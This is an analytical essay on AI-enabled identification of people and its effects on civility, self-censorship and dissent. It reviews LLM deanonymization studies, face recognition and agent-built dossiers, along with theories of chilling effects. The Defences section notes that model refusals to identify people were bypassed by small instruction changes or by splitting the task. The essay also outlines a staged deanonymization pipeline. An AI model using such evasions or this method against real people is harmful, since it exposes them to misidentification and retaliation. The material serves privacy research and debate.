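# Does AI that can identify anyone improve public behavior? The evidence on civility, self-censorship and dissent

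## The claim that identifiable people behave better

AI attribution is the use of artificial intelligence to link an act, text, image or online account to a particular person. A camera network with face recognition can identify a passer-by in the street, and a language model can link an unsigned post to its writer by comparing it with signed writing. Investigators could always make such links by hand, but the work took so long that they made few. Most people therefore had what lawyers call practical obscurity, meaning that the facts about them were scattered and took too much work to find and combine.

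AI makes it easier to identify people, and there is disagreement about how this will change public behavior. Some expect less crime and abuse because wrongdoers will know that someone can name them. Others expect a chilling effect, in which people also give up lawful speech and conduct because they fear surveillance or punishment. Both predictions could be right, since the same camera or real-name rule might deter both a bully and a whistleblower.

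### Who makes the claim

The best-known recent version of this claim comes from Larry Ellison, cofounder and chairman of the software company Oracle, speaking to financial analysts in September 2024. 404 Media's *Larry Ellison's AI-Powered Surveillance Dystopia Is Already Here* prints the remarks at length. Ellison described police body cameras that never switch off, along with car cameras and drones, all sending video to a center where AI constantly checks it. An officer could ask for two minutes of privacy, but the camera would keep recording, and only a court order would give access to that footage. Ellison gave the example of a case in Memphis in which five officers beat a man to death. The software would detect such a beating and immediately alert the chief of police. Ellison concluded that the police "would be on their best behavior", and predicted the same of citizens because the system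 records and reports everything.

Headlines focused on Ellison's claim about citizens, but his claim about police matters too, because together they imply that people behave better on camera whether or not they hold power. Ellison explained why this would happen but cited no study. Within a week, Hetzner (2024), in *Larry Ellison predicts rise of the modern surveillance state*, pointed to a case that didn't fit. Body cameras worn by a Miami-Dade officer's colleagues had just filmed him using excessive force on the football player Tyreek Hill. One case does not refute a general tendency, but it does show that people can behave badly even when they are almost certain to be recorded. Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney object on other grounds in *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (Schneier on Security, 2026), arguing that the chilling effects are the purpose of such systems.

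An older version of the claim concerns real names online. In 2011 Randi Zuckerberg, then Facebook's marketing director, told a panel that online anonymity should end. People "behave a lot better when they have their real names down", Zuckerberg said, a remark that *Deliberation and Identity Rules* (Moore, Fredheim and colleagues, 2020) quotes as typical of the debate. *Anonymity, Pseudonymity, and Deliberation* (Moore, 2018) finds the underlying argument in the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who opposed the secret ballot. Mill thought that voters who expect to answer for a vote will consider beforehand how they could defend it, and will drop choices they can't defend. He knew that employers or landlords might punish votes they disliked, but judged this the smaller danger at the time. Much of the present dispute is about whether that judgment still holds, and for whom.

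Moore also sets out the modern case for identification, which starts with the victims of anonymous abuse. In 2007 two Yale law students sued over anonymous abuse by classmates on a message board called AutoAdmit. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum saw an imbalance, because the women suffered the consequences in their real lives while the abusers kept theirs out of reach. Saul Levmore, a legal scholar, predicted that respectable sites would eventually require identification, and thought most people should not mourn what was lost.

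Politicians and commentators still press the claim. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wants to require people to use their real names online, which Reuter (2026) opposes in *Eine Klarnamenpflicht schadet der Demokratie*. In October 2026, after an attack on an Australian member of parliament, Eslake (2026) called for a law requiring platforms to obtain and publish commenters' real names in *We should tear down the veil of pusillanimous anonymity*. Like Zuckerberg, Eslake argues that many people write things anonymously that they would never write if others could identify them.

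### Brin's condition, and the view that anonymity is ending anyway

The science-fiction author David Brin accepts much of this, provided that citizens can also watch the authorities. In *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the first chapter of his 1998 book *The Transparent Society*, he imagines two cities with cameras on every lamp post and almost no street crime. Only the police can see the pictures in the first city, while any citizen of the second can view any camera, including those in police headquarters and the camera control room. An officer in the second city takes great care when arresting a teenage shoplifter because she knows that strangers may be watching. Brin calls this arrangement "reciprocal transparency".

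Crime falls in both cities, so Brin's preference between them rests on who gets watched and by whom, not on deterrence. Ellison's plan includes supervision of the police, but it still looks closer to the first city. Chiefs would see their officers and Oracle would monitor everyone, but Ellison offered the public no view of the chiefs or of Oracle. In *Privacy and Power*, Schneier (2008) doubted that mutual watching could repair the damage, and argued that surveillance of everybody, without warrant or probable cause, fosters control. Brin's view has changed little since. At a convention in August 2025, he said that people today have more freedom than their ancestors because they can look back at the powerful and hold them accountable, according to Cosmic Log's *How watching the watchers could help stop Big Brother* (2025).

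Brin also thinks that no law will keep the cameras away. Kelsey Piper makes a similar prediction about anonymous writing in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. After an AI model named her as the author of 125 words from an unpublished draft, she expects anonymity to end for anyone who publishes a lot. She calls this predictable but does not think it is good, and she defends anonymity as the only protection for people whose lives or opinions their society will not tolerate. Her forecast is about technology and is not evidence for or against Ellison's and Zuckerberg's claim, because people who lose their anonymity may behave better, behave worse or just say less.

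### Traceability, durability and connectedness

Besides being anonymous or identified, people can be pseudonymous, a possibility both camps tend to overlook. An anonymous speaker acts in public but conceals who they are. A pseudonymous speaker does so under an invented name, which may last an afternoon or a lifetime, as "Publius" did in the famous essays supporting the United States Constitution. A speaker who uses a real name gives the audience a way to find the rest of that person's life. A durable pseudonym, one that lasts and gains a reputation, does not fit neatly into either category, because its holder has something to lose but remains unknown.

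Moore and colleagues therefore replace the contrast with three properties, each a matter of degree. *Traceability* is how easily an observer, such as the state or an advertiser, can link a statement to a real person, though the other people in the conversation may not learn who that person is. *Durability* is how hard it is to drop one identity and take up another. People who can easily change names can escape a bad reputation. *Connectedness* is how far a statement made in one setting can be linked to its speaker in others, such as work or family, and how much the audience can see of the speaker's life.

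Suppose a nurse comments on a local newspaper's website about staffing at her hospital. At first, all three properties are low because she can pick a new name whenever she likes and the site checks nothing.

- The site then makes every new name wait a month before its comments appear. Nobody has learned who she is, but she now has a reason to keep one name, "Nightshift", and to look after its reputation. Only durability has risen.
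- Next the site asks existing users for a phone number, which it keeps to itself and will give up only to a court. Other readers still see "Nightshift", the same name as before, and know no more about her. Only traceability has risen.
- Finally the site replaces "Nightshift" with her legal name and photograph, and copies her comments to her social media page. The police could already find her, and she was already attached to one identity. But her ward manager can now read what she thinks of the rota. The change is in connectedness.

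Real proposals combine these to different degrees. Victoria, an Australian state, proposed in July 2026 to let a tribunal order platforms to reveal who runs an anonymous account in cases of vilification (Stan, 2026, *Victoria proposes forcing social media platforms to unmask anonymous accounts*). This would raise traceability without changing the names users display. Eslake's proposal would raise connectedness as well. The difference matters to the case from victims because punishing an abuser doesn't require users to display their names publicly. As Moore points out, a platform can hold a user's identity for the authorities while masking it from everyone else.

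AI attribution changes the nurse's position in a way that none of the site's three rules did. Suppose she is back at the start, with throwaway names and no checks. Someone runs her comments through a model, which matches them to a signed article she once wrote for a nursing newsletter. Traceability has gone up, and whoever traces her needs no court order or help from the site. If that person is her manager, or tells her manager, connectedness has gone up too. Schneier and Penney describe a facial recognition system in Beijing that recognized a loan defaulter at a crossing and put his name and citizen number on a billboard there. Combined records have the same effect. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 Ellison urged governments to bring the data they hold on citizens, now spread over thousands of databases, into one that AI can use.

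Durability does not change, because the nurse can still open a new account tomorrow, and other readers will see a stranger with no record to protect. A determined observer might match the new account to the old one by its writing style, so changing her name hides her less than it used to. But unless that observer publishes the match, other commenters cannot hold her to anything she wrote last week. She is then in the unusual position of being traceable by outsiders while having no standing in the conversation itself.

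So evidence about one property may not apply to another. If a forum becomes more civil after making throwaway accounts harder to open, that is evidence about durability, and it gives little reason to expect the same from a tool that only unmasks people. Moore and colleagues call traceability important to public discussion, both because it can chill speech and because it can be used against abusers, but they leave it out of their analysis because they are interested in what commenters can see of one another. Their framework is the most useful one available for sorting the evidence, but their data can't show what happens when outsiders can trace everyone.

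### What "better behavior" could mean

Ellison was talking about police brutality and crime, Zuckerberg about rude comments, and Mill about reasons that a voter could give in public. A change in identity rules can improve one of these while making another worse, so at least five outcomes are worth measuring separately.

**Less law-breaking** is the natural test of Ellison's claim, and police or court records can often provide the data. Whether fewer offenses are a good thing depends on the law. Where a state forbids criticism of its leaders, a fall in offenses may only mean that people criticize those leaders less.

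Researchers usually measure incivility, such as insults and swearing, as a share of all comments, though definitions vary from study to study. The share can fall because the same people write more politely or because rude people leave. Researchers can tell which happened only if they follow individuals over time.

The number of abusive comments can fall even if their share of all comments does not, and the number may matter more to the people being abused. Suppose a site carries 1,000 comments a day, 100 of them abusive, and after a real-name rule it carries 400, 40 of them abusive. The number of abusive comments has fallen by 60 percent, but they still make up 10 percent of the total, and the site has also lost 540 civil comments a day.

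Behaving better can mean writing better-argued comments, which is different from being polite. Moore and colleagues measure "cognitive complexity", a set of features in the wording that they take as a sign of argument and justification. They note that it does not capture the quality of a discussion as a whole.

The fifth outcome is **who still takes part, and with what range of views**. The first four describe only the conduct that remains, so all of them can improve because people have gone quiet. In earlier research that Moore and colleagues review, Hille and Bakker found that comments improved when news sites moved them to Facebook, but the main effect was a fall in their number. Moore offers a rough argument that numbers matter, because a forum that shrinks to a tenth of its size will probably lose some of its variety too. The loss may also be uneven. People who hold unpopular opinions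 have more reason for self-censorship, which means withholding an opinion because of how others may react. Some may go further and state an opinion they do not hold, which economists and political scientists call preference falsification. Counting insults does not detect this.

We put most weight on the last of these when judging speech and on the first when judging street crime, though reasonable people could disagree.

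### What each kind of study can show

In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to act under their names or without them, so any difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce comes from the assignment. They can also vary one property at a time. But the sessions tend to be short, and participants rarely risk losing a job or being arrested.

A natural experiment compares people or periods affected by a real change, such as a new law or login rule, with others that were not. Moore and colleagues did this with two rule changes at the Huffington Post. The users and the stakes are real, but the effect can be hard to isolate because other things may change in the same weeks and a single rule often alters two properties at once.

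Records of searches, page views or posts show what people did without relying on their own accounts, but they don't show why, so the effects of fear and boredom can look the same. Surveys can cover reasons and opinions that people kept to themselves, but the answers depend on memory and honesty, and a person who fears identification may be just as guarded with a pollster. A case report can establish that police or an employer identified a particular critic, and how, but it can't show how often this happens or how many people read about the case and decided to stay at home.

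## How well AI can identify people

Ellison's prediction assumes that the system watching people can identify them correctly. Practical obscurity used to keep most people who write online from being identified.

*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) explains that courts have treated this obscurity as a form of privacy. In 2014 the European Union's highest court ordered Google to remove a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debt from its search results. The notice was public, but the court held that a search engine can invade privacy by bringing public facts together. United States law recognizes the same idea, and American courts treat long-term tracking of a person's movements as a search under the Constitution, even if any passer-by could have seen each movement.

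### From an unsigned account to a name

Deanonymization, finding the real identity behind an anonymous or pseudonymous account, is older than language models. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb, using only a handful of films per person. But their method needed data already sorted into titles, scores and dates, and forum comments aren't sorted that way. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues removed this requirement in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) by using large language models to do the sorting and matching.

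They divide the work into four stages. In the earlier example of the nurse who comments on hospital staffing under a made-up name, someone might have her comments and a large collection of professional profiles that includes hers.

- *Extract.* A language model reads her comments and lists whatever would distinguish her from other people, such as a region, a specialty, a previous career or an unusual hobby. It drops jokes and one-word replies.
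- *Search.* Software turns her list and every professional profile into strings of numbers called embeddings. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the profiles closest to hers make a shortlist.
- *Reason.* A language model reads the shortlist and picks the likeliest person, or nobody. A stronger model may then check that choice for contradictions.
- *Calibrate.* Each proposed match receives a confidence score, and the attacker discards those below a chosen cutoff.

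Raising the cutoff increases precision, the share of claimed identifications that are right, but lowers recall, the share of all targets that the attack correctly identifies. A high cutoff gives few names, nearly all of them right, and lowering it adds both correct names and mistakes.

Lermen and colleagues took 987 profiles from LinkedIn, the professional networking site, and looked for the same people among about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. At 99 percent precision, an adaptation of the Netflix method found 0.1 percent of them. The extract and search stages found 4.4 percent, and adding the reasoning stage raised this to 45.1 percent. The researchers say the models use the same clues a skilled investigator would, so the main change is the cost.

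A larger pool of candidate accounts gave people only moderate protection. When 90 percent of proposed matches were correct, the share of true matches found fell from 68 percent with 1,000 candidate accounts to 55 percent with 89,000. If that trend continued, the share would be about 45 percent with a million, though the researchers did not test a pool that large.

The method did much worse when it had less information. In another test, the researchers divided the comments of 9,781 Reddit users into those from the site's main film forum and those from smaller film forums, and reduced both halves to film reviews. At 99 percent precision, the method correctly matched only 2.8 percent of users. Nearly half had mentioned just one of the same films in both halves. At 90 percent precision, it correctly matched 3 percent of those users and 48 percent of users who had mentioned ten or more of the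 same films in both. Frequent contributors to public discussion are therefore the easiest to identify.

The researchers also split Reddit users' histories by date, leaving a one-year gap between the halves and keeping all topics. This resembles what happens when someone abandons one account and then opens another. They could match about a third of the halves at 99 percent precision.

### An agent that searches the web

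In those tests the software chose from a fixed set of candidates. Lermen and colleagues also built an agent, a language model that searches the web and decides what to look up next. They gave it only a description of each person, based on that person's writing. The agent cost $1 to $4 per profile and did in minutes what could take a human investigator hours.

| People the agent tried to identify | Targets | Named correctly | Named wrongly | Precision |
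|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 90% |
| Reddit users on academic forums | 25 | 13 | 5 | 72% |
| Reddit users asking for career advice | 36 | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Scientists interviewed about AI | 33 | 9 | 2 | 82% |

The Hacker News result is the most widely quoted, but it overstates the danger to a typical anonymous account. Lermen and colleagues needed to know who the users were to score the agent, so they chose people who had posted a link to their own LinkedIn profile. They then removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers, but kept employers, universities, locations and interests. People who openly reveal their identity have little reason to be careful about such details, and Lermen and colleagues say these profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. Their test on split Reddit accounts has a similar weakness, because two halves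 of one account are probably more alike than a person's official and secret accounts.

The scientists are a better test because the AI company Anthropic had tried to hide their identities. It removed some identifying details before publishing 125 interviews in which scientists discussed how they use AI. The researcher Tianshi Li then used an AI agent to match project descriptions in the transcripts to published papers, and identified 6 scientists from 24 interviews. Lermen and colleagues tried the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research and identified 9, which is 27 percent of those they tried and 7 percent of all 125. Nobody has confirmed the names, so the researchers judged the matches themselves, and they rejected two that the transcripts contradicted. Still, the scientists had volunteered to talk about AI on the understanding that their identities were protected, which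 matters to anyone who runs a public consultation on AI.

These figures all come from models available by early 2026. Stronger models have come out since, so the same tests would probably give higher numbers today.

### How many of the names would be wrong

The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 Hacker News users and gave a wrong name for 25, or 7.4 percent. The error rate may be higher in practice, because all 338 had a LinkedIn profile for the agent to find. Many real accounts belong to people whom no search would turn up, perhaps because they have published nothing under their own names, and any name the agent gives for those accounts is wrong.

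Suppose a hospital group runs the agent on 1,000 accounts that have criticized it, and only 100 of them have findable owners. If the agent does as well as it did on Hacker News, it will correctly name 67 of those owners and misname 7. If it also names someone for 7.4 percent of the other 900 accounts, that adds another 67 wrong names. The hospital group would then have 141 names, fewer than half of them right, and no easy way to tell which.

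The true figure could be worse, because the Hacker News test included only accounts whose owners could be found. The 7.4 percent is therefore only a guess at how often the agent would name someone when the owner can't be found. The agent failed to identify 112 of the Hacker News users and gave a wrong name for 25 of them, or 22 percent. If it gave wrong names at that rate for the hospital group's 900 unfindable critics, the list would contain about 208 wrong names, and only a quarter of the names on it would be right.

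Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this problem. Let π be the share of accounts with a findable owner. Of those accounts, the attack names the right person for a share T and the wrong person for a share M. Of the accounts without a findable owner, it names somebody anyway for a share F. Then:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

With the hospital group's numbers, π is 0.1, T is 0.67, and M and F are both 0.074, which gives a precision of about 0.47. As π falls, the term with F outweighs the others, and most of the names will be wrong unless F is very small.

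The researchers estimated F for the Reddit histories split by date, after adding 5,000 accounts that had no match. By raising the cutoff, they could reject almost all false names. They calculate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the attack would find at least 9 percent of the matches at 90 percent precision. This counts seriously against the hospital example, because it suggests that a patient attacker can avoid most false accusations by accepting far fewer names.

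But the result for one match in 10,000 accounts is uncertain. When matches are that rare, 90 percent precision allows a false name for only about one unmatched account in a million. A test with 5,000 unmatched accounts is too small to measure so low a rate. Even if it finds no errors, the true rate could be as high as about 6 in 10,000. At that rate, searching a million accounts would yield 9 right names and about 600 wrong ones. The evidence is stronger when matches are more common. If one account in ten had a match, the same strict cutoff would still be right roughly nine times in ten, even at that error rate.

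The Hacker News agent has no cutoff to raise, because it either gives a name or declines to. Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over from their test profiles to real accounts, since a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to err more often on an average profile. Even if they are right, precision also depends on how many accounts have a findable owner, which an attacker usually won't know. An angry employer may also not be well calibrated. Someone who never wrote a word could come under suspicion, however well they had behaved.

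### Identifying a writer by style

Lermen and colleagues rely mostly on what people reveal about their lives. Authorship attribution, an older field, also uses writing style, including sentence length, punctuation and word choice, so it is a threat even to writers who disclose nothing personal.

*Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested whether an AI agent using a model from April 2025 could identify who wrote a news article. The agent first lists possible authors, then compares the article with samples of their writing. The first step only narrows the search, since a list of 20 candidates includes at least 19 wrong people. With only the article and a web search, the agent included the true author in a list of 20 for 1.2 percent of articles, and in a list of 100 for 21 percent. When the researchers gave it a database of other articles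 by a large pool of authors, those figures rose to 78 percent and 93 percent.

The agent also did only moderately well when it had a single suspect, who had written half the articles in the test. With ten samples of the suspect's writing and no database, it scored 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, while two simpler methods scored about 0.5.

Style seems to identify people mainly when someone has already collected a lot of their signed writing. A newspaper columnist's work is easy to collect, which may explain why an AI model could recognize Kelsey Piper from 125 unpublished words. The nurse, who has one article in a newsletter, is more likely to be identified because she mentions where she trained than because of her style.

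Academic reviewing also depends on anonymity, because scholars often judge one another's papers without names attached. In *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested whether AI could find texts by the same author in anonymized review data. They divided tens of thousands of texts into small groups, had a language model pick the one in each group most likely to share an author with a target text, and repeated this with the winners. They report accuracy "well above chance". But in a pool of 20,000 texts, a random guess would be right once in 20,000 tries, so a method could do far better than chance and still usually be wrong. Linking two reviews also doesn't identify the author unless one of them is signed or its author is known in some other way.

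### Faces

Face recognition software turns a face into a set of numbers, compares it with stored photographs and reports those that are similar enough. Its reliability depends heavily on the task. Checking a traveler against a passport takes one comparison, but finding a stranger in a police database may take millions, each with a small chance of a false match. If that chance is one in a million, a false match is very unlikely in the passport check, but a search of 30 million photographs would return about 30 false matches, even if the person was not in the database.

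Police can do serious harm if they treat a lookalike as a culprit. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, notes that police in the United States arrested a Black man after an incorrect match. Misidentifying a person's face is in some ways worse than misattributing a comment to them, because they can't replace their face as they could an online account.

General-purpose AI models are much less consistent at re-identifying people than at linking accounts. *Kierston & KierstonBench* (2026) tested 16 current models on investigation and surveillance tasks in a simulation of Allentown, Pennsylvania, which is tidier than a real city. All 16 got full marks for account resolution, the task closest to what Lermen and colleagues did. On person re-identification, which usually means recognizing the same individual in separate sightings, five models got full marks and ten scored below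 zero.

Companies are starting to combine face recognition with automated searches for personal information. In September 2026, Lacsina reported in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* that the face-search company Clearview was testing a tool that takes a face match and looks for possible addresses, employers, aliases, associates and social media accounts. If the match is wrong, the tool could produce a detailed file on the wrong person.

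### From a name to a dossier

Paleka and colleagues tested how much an AI agent could find out about a person from their name and enough information to rule out namesakes. About 140 volunteers agreed to be investigated, and Antipov (2026) describes the results in detail in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*. The agent could use social media, public registers, photographs and commercial databases, including services that search past data leaks, but it had no access to closed government or company systems. The average dossier had about 12,800 words and 12 photographs, and cost around $100.

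Eighty-nine of the volunteers read their dossiers in full and answered questions about them. On average, they rated the accuracy 8.2 out of 10. Their median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to produce something similar, and 12 percent doubted that a specialist could do it at all. About 80 percent found at least one fact they thought would be extremely hard to discover, and 27 percent rated the potential harm from disclosure as high.

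The researchers also hired three professional private investigators, who charged $72 an hour on average, to compete with the agent on 88 questions about seven of the volunteers. The questions covered family, relationships, home addresses and similar matters. The investigators could use their usual tools, including paid databases and AI services. They spent about four hours on each case and answered 55 percent of the questions correctly, at an average cost of $284. The agent matched their accuracy for $16, about 18 times less. With an average budget of $70, it answered 78 percent correctly, including 15 questions that none of the investigators had been able to answer.

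The sample was only seven people, and the comparison somewhat favors the agent because the investigators could not interview witnesses or visit places, as they might in an ordinary case. These restrictions matter less for judging whether someone would bother to investigate an ordinary person. Many people could afford $16 to learn about a stranger who annoyed them online, but few would pay for interviews and site visits.

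The dossiers exposed things people thought they had kept private. The agent compared the dates of one volunteer's two relationships and found that they overlapped, revealing an affair the volunteer had thought "well hidden". It worked out a home address from a family's email domain name. It connected another volunteer to a father who was a colonel, although neither had publicly mentioned the link. Other dossiers included a father who had disappeared from the family home and a relative in a psychiatric institution. The agent also linked anonymous accounts to their owners. Some of the evidence came from relatives and friends, so a volunteer who had posted nothing careless could still be exposed.

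The dossiers also contained errors, and almost 97 percent of the volunteers found at least one. When the researchers checked 20 dossiers in detail, they found that about 3 percent of the statements were false, and they could not determine whether another 2 percent were true. With 3 percent false, a dossier of 300 statements would contain about nine false ones. In one case the agent mistook a family cat's Facebook page for the profile of the volunteer's sister. In another it wrongly cast doubt on a volunteer's professional achievements, which could do real damage if an employer read it.

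Lermen and colleagues' agent mainly raises traceability, because it links a statement to the person who made it, while Paleka and colleagues' agent mainly raises connectedness. A manager who already knows the nurse's name could use something like the second agent to find out about her politics, her family and what she writes in the evenings. The Chinese news report *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (爱范儿, 2026) reports that the study went through ethics review and that the researchers have not released their agent. Keeping it private will slow some people down, but the team built it from AI models and sources that others can use.

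### Defenses

Platforms can make it harder to collect their users' posts in bulk. In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen considers this the most effective short-term measure and recommends limiting how fast outsiders can download data, detecting automated copying and restricting bulk exports. None of these experiments measured how much this would help. Such limits should make it harder to search a whole platform, but they will do less to protect a single target whose comments anyone can read in an afternoon. They also do not protect posts already in public archives, where Lermen and colleagues got their Reddit comments.

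Organizations can remove identifying details before publishing data about people, as Anthropic tried to do with its interviews. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest search engines to share search records with competitors in anonymized form. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) describes an attempt to defeat the European Commission's anonymization measures with help from Google's Gemini model. Each confirmed match took three hours of work, or about €105 of labor at average European wages. That would deter a casual snoop but be a small expense for a company or government.

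AI companies can train their models to refuse requests to identify people, and can watch for users who make them. In some of Lermen and colleagues' tests the agents refused, but small changes to the instructions got around this. An attacker can also divide the job into tasks, such as summarizing a profile or ranking a list, that the company would have trouble telling apart from ordinary use. Neither measure protects against misuse of downloadable models, since users can remove the safeguards and no company monitors what they do.

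Writers can have AI rewrite their text before they post it. Zhang and Zhang, in their study of news articles, guide the rewriting with their agent's explanation of how it recognized an author, and report that this makes authors harder to identify while preserving the meaning. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) tests a rewriting system called AURA against agents that search the web. Human judges found that 87 percent of AURA's rewritten passages introduced no false information, compared with 50 percent when a model rewrote the text in one pass from a minimal instruction. Even AURA therefore added something untrue to about one passage in eight, which is a serious drawback for someone who wants to report a problem accurately. AURA also has no formal privacy guarantee, and later agents may be able to identify authors whom today's agents cannot.

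The remaining option is to reveal less. Lermen suggests that people with pseudonymous accounts ask themselves whether a team of smart investigators could identify them from their posts. If so, an AI agent probably could too. This is sensible advice, but following it makes the discussion less useful to everyone else. The nurse could protect herself by never mentioning her hospital, her specialty or how long she has worked there, but those details make her comments about staffing worth reading.

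## Theories of why identification changes speech

The nurse has to weigh what her comments are worth to her against the chance that her manager will identify her. The economist Gary Becker based a theory of crime on this kind of calculation in 1968. In his theory, people multiply the penalty for an act by the chance of receiving it, and go ahead if the result is smaller than their gain. Someone who could gain 50 from an offense with a fine of 1,000 would commit it if the police caught fewer than one offender in 20.

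Ellison's and Zuckerberg's predictions follow from this theory, because identification raises the chance of a penalty and leaves the gain unchanged. But the theory applies to any act that someone is able and willing to punish, whether or not it does harm.

### An insult and a criticism

Suppose an insulting comment is worth 2 to its author, in arbitrary units, and the author loses 100 if punished. A comment criticizing an employer is worth 5, but its author could lose a job worth 1,000. For simplicity, suppose also that identification always leads to the penalty.

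| Chance of identification | Expected cost of the insult | Does the author post it? | Expected cost of the criticism | Does the author post it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| 1% | 1 | Yes | 10 | No |
| 5% | 5 | No | 50 | No |

Posting the useful criticism stops being worthwhile when the chance of identification reaches 0.5 percent, while posting the insult stops being worthwhile at 2 percent. At 0.1 percent, both people post. At 1 percent, the forum loses only the criticism, and at 5 percent it loses both comments.

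Some other numbers would reverse the order, but these seem fairly realistic. People who post abuse often face nothing worse than a deleted comment or a suspended account, while a job is among the most valuable things most people can lose. The sums also leave out effects on other people, which someone who weighs only her own gains and losses would ignore. Patients, for example, might gain far more from the nurse's criticism than she does.

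Changing the penalties can deter the insult without deterring the nurse's criticism, which identification can't do. Suppose the law stopped employers from firing their critics, and the worst the nurse could expect was some unpleasantness, equivalent to a penalty of 50. At a 5 percent chance of identification, her expected penalty would be 2.5 and she would post. The expected penalty for the insult would still be 5, so its author would still keep quiet.

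False matches weaken the deterrent because people who stay silent can still be punished. If 1 percent of the staff who post nothing would lose their jobs because of a mistaken identification, silence saves the nurse 40 instead of 50, which is still more than enough to keep her quiet.

### Fear of the law

Becker was writing about crime, but Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, applied similar reasoning to people who have broken no law. His article became the leading legal account of the chilling effect. Courts make mistakes, so even a speaker who knows her words are lawful has to consider the risk that a judge will decide otherwise and the cost of defending herself. According to Freedom Forum's *Chilling Effect*, Supreme Court Justice Elena Kagan listed much the same fears in a 2023 case about threats: misjudging whether a statement is a threat, the legal system getting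 it wrong, and legal bills.

Schauer distinguished the chilling effect, in which people are deterred from lawful speech, from "benign deterrence", in which the law discourages what it is meant to discourage. Identification increases both. A hospital can't take a lawsuit against an anonymous commenter called "Nightshift" very far until it knows who she is. Once it does, it can threaten her with years of legal expenses over a comment that any court would eventually find lawful. Better courts would only partly solve this, because she would have to pay a lawyer even if she was certain to win.

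### Fear of standing out

Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, argues that it is probably time to abandon Schauer's theory. People seldom know the law in any detail, and Penney cites a large body of research suggesting that they don't weigh risks and benefits as the theory requires. He also cites a review that found the effects of deterrence "modest to negligible", although criminologists disagree about how far this holds when the chance of getting caught, rather than the penalty, increases. People also hold back when they face no obvious legal threat. For example, fewer people read Wikipedia articles about terrorism after the 2013 revelations about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, even though reading them was legal.

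Penney proposes instead that people who are unsure what is allowed or who might be watching copy what others do, partly to get things right and partly to avoid disapproval. He draws on Robert Ellickson's study of California ranchers, who ignored their legal rights and settled disputes over stray cattle by local custom, which they enforced with gossip. On this view, a chilling effect includes conformity as well as silence. The nurse might keep posting, but write what she thinks a sensible nurse would write. An earlier article, *The Conforming Effect*, makes a similar case and adds that people under surveillance may conform without noticing.

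The two theories disagree about vague laws. Schauer would expect a vague law to frighten people because they can't tell what it forbids. Penney expects only a weak effect, because most people have never heard of the law and others will read it however suits them. He expects a stronger effect from surveillance and the strongest from a legal threat addressed to one person. He plots this as a "chilling effects curve", based on people's answers about imaginary scenarios.

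The curve is weaker evidence for conformity than it looks, because a quadratic curve fitted to three levels of "personalization" can pass exactly through any three averages. Becker's theory would also predict the same order, since a person who receives a legal threat has good reason to think a penalty more likely. The Wikipedia example doesn't rule out deterrence either, because a reader might fear a watch list or trouble at an airport. A better test would use an observer with no power to punish. If people still changed what they wrote, fear of a penalty would be a poor explanation. Penney himself accepts that deterrence plays a role where enforcement targets particular people, and conformity and deterrence probably both operate.

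Penney also suggests how to tell a desirable chill from an undesirable one. He is more willing to accept a chill that comes from a democratically enacted law than one that comes from an authoritarian state or an unaccountable company, and less willing to accept one that affects everyone at once or falls on marginalized groups. He admits these criteria are sketchy, but they would distinguish the insult from the criticism, which the sums above do not.

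### What anonymity does to the speaker

According to deindividuation, an old theory in psychology, people in a crowd or behind a mask lose their sense of themselves as individuals, and with it much of their restraint. If this is right, anonymity should lead to more abuse in almost any setting.

In 2004 the psychologist John Suler described a similar "online disinhibition effect", with two differences. He thought disinhibition could be benign as well as toxic, because people also confess fears, ask for help and show unusual kindness when they feel hidden. He also considered anonymity only one of six causes, which included not seeing the other person's face and not having to deal with their reaction straight away. A real-name rule changes neither of these, so on Suler's account it should reduce abuse only partly, and should discourage some confessions too. Moore gives the example of a teenager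 from a repressive religious community who can talk about his sexuality online because he is anonymous, though anonymity also lets strangers be cruel to him for it.

The social identity model of deindividuation effects (SIDE) explains the same situation differently. Its developers, including the psychologists Stephen Reicher, Russell Spears and Tom Postmes, argued that anonymous people switch to a shared identity rather than losing their identity. When members of a group can't see one another's individual traits, they think of themselves more as members and follow the group's norms more closely. Anonymity would then make a forum for bereaved parents gentler and a forum for rival football fans nastier. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anonymity, Identity, and Lies* also argues that anonymity only sometimes weakens the pressure to follow norms.

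SIDE predicts conformity under anonymity, and Penney's theory predicts it under observation. The theories are compatible because they involve different audiences. An anonymous nurse on a nurses' forum follows the norms of nurses, who may expect frankness. If she posts under her real name, her manager, patients and relatives can read the same comment. Researchers call this mixing of audiences "context collapse", and it probably leads people to write what the most easily offended reader would accept. SIDE's developers also recognized that people who are identifiable to a powerful outsider may choose to hide group behavior that the outsider would punish.

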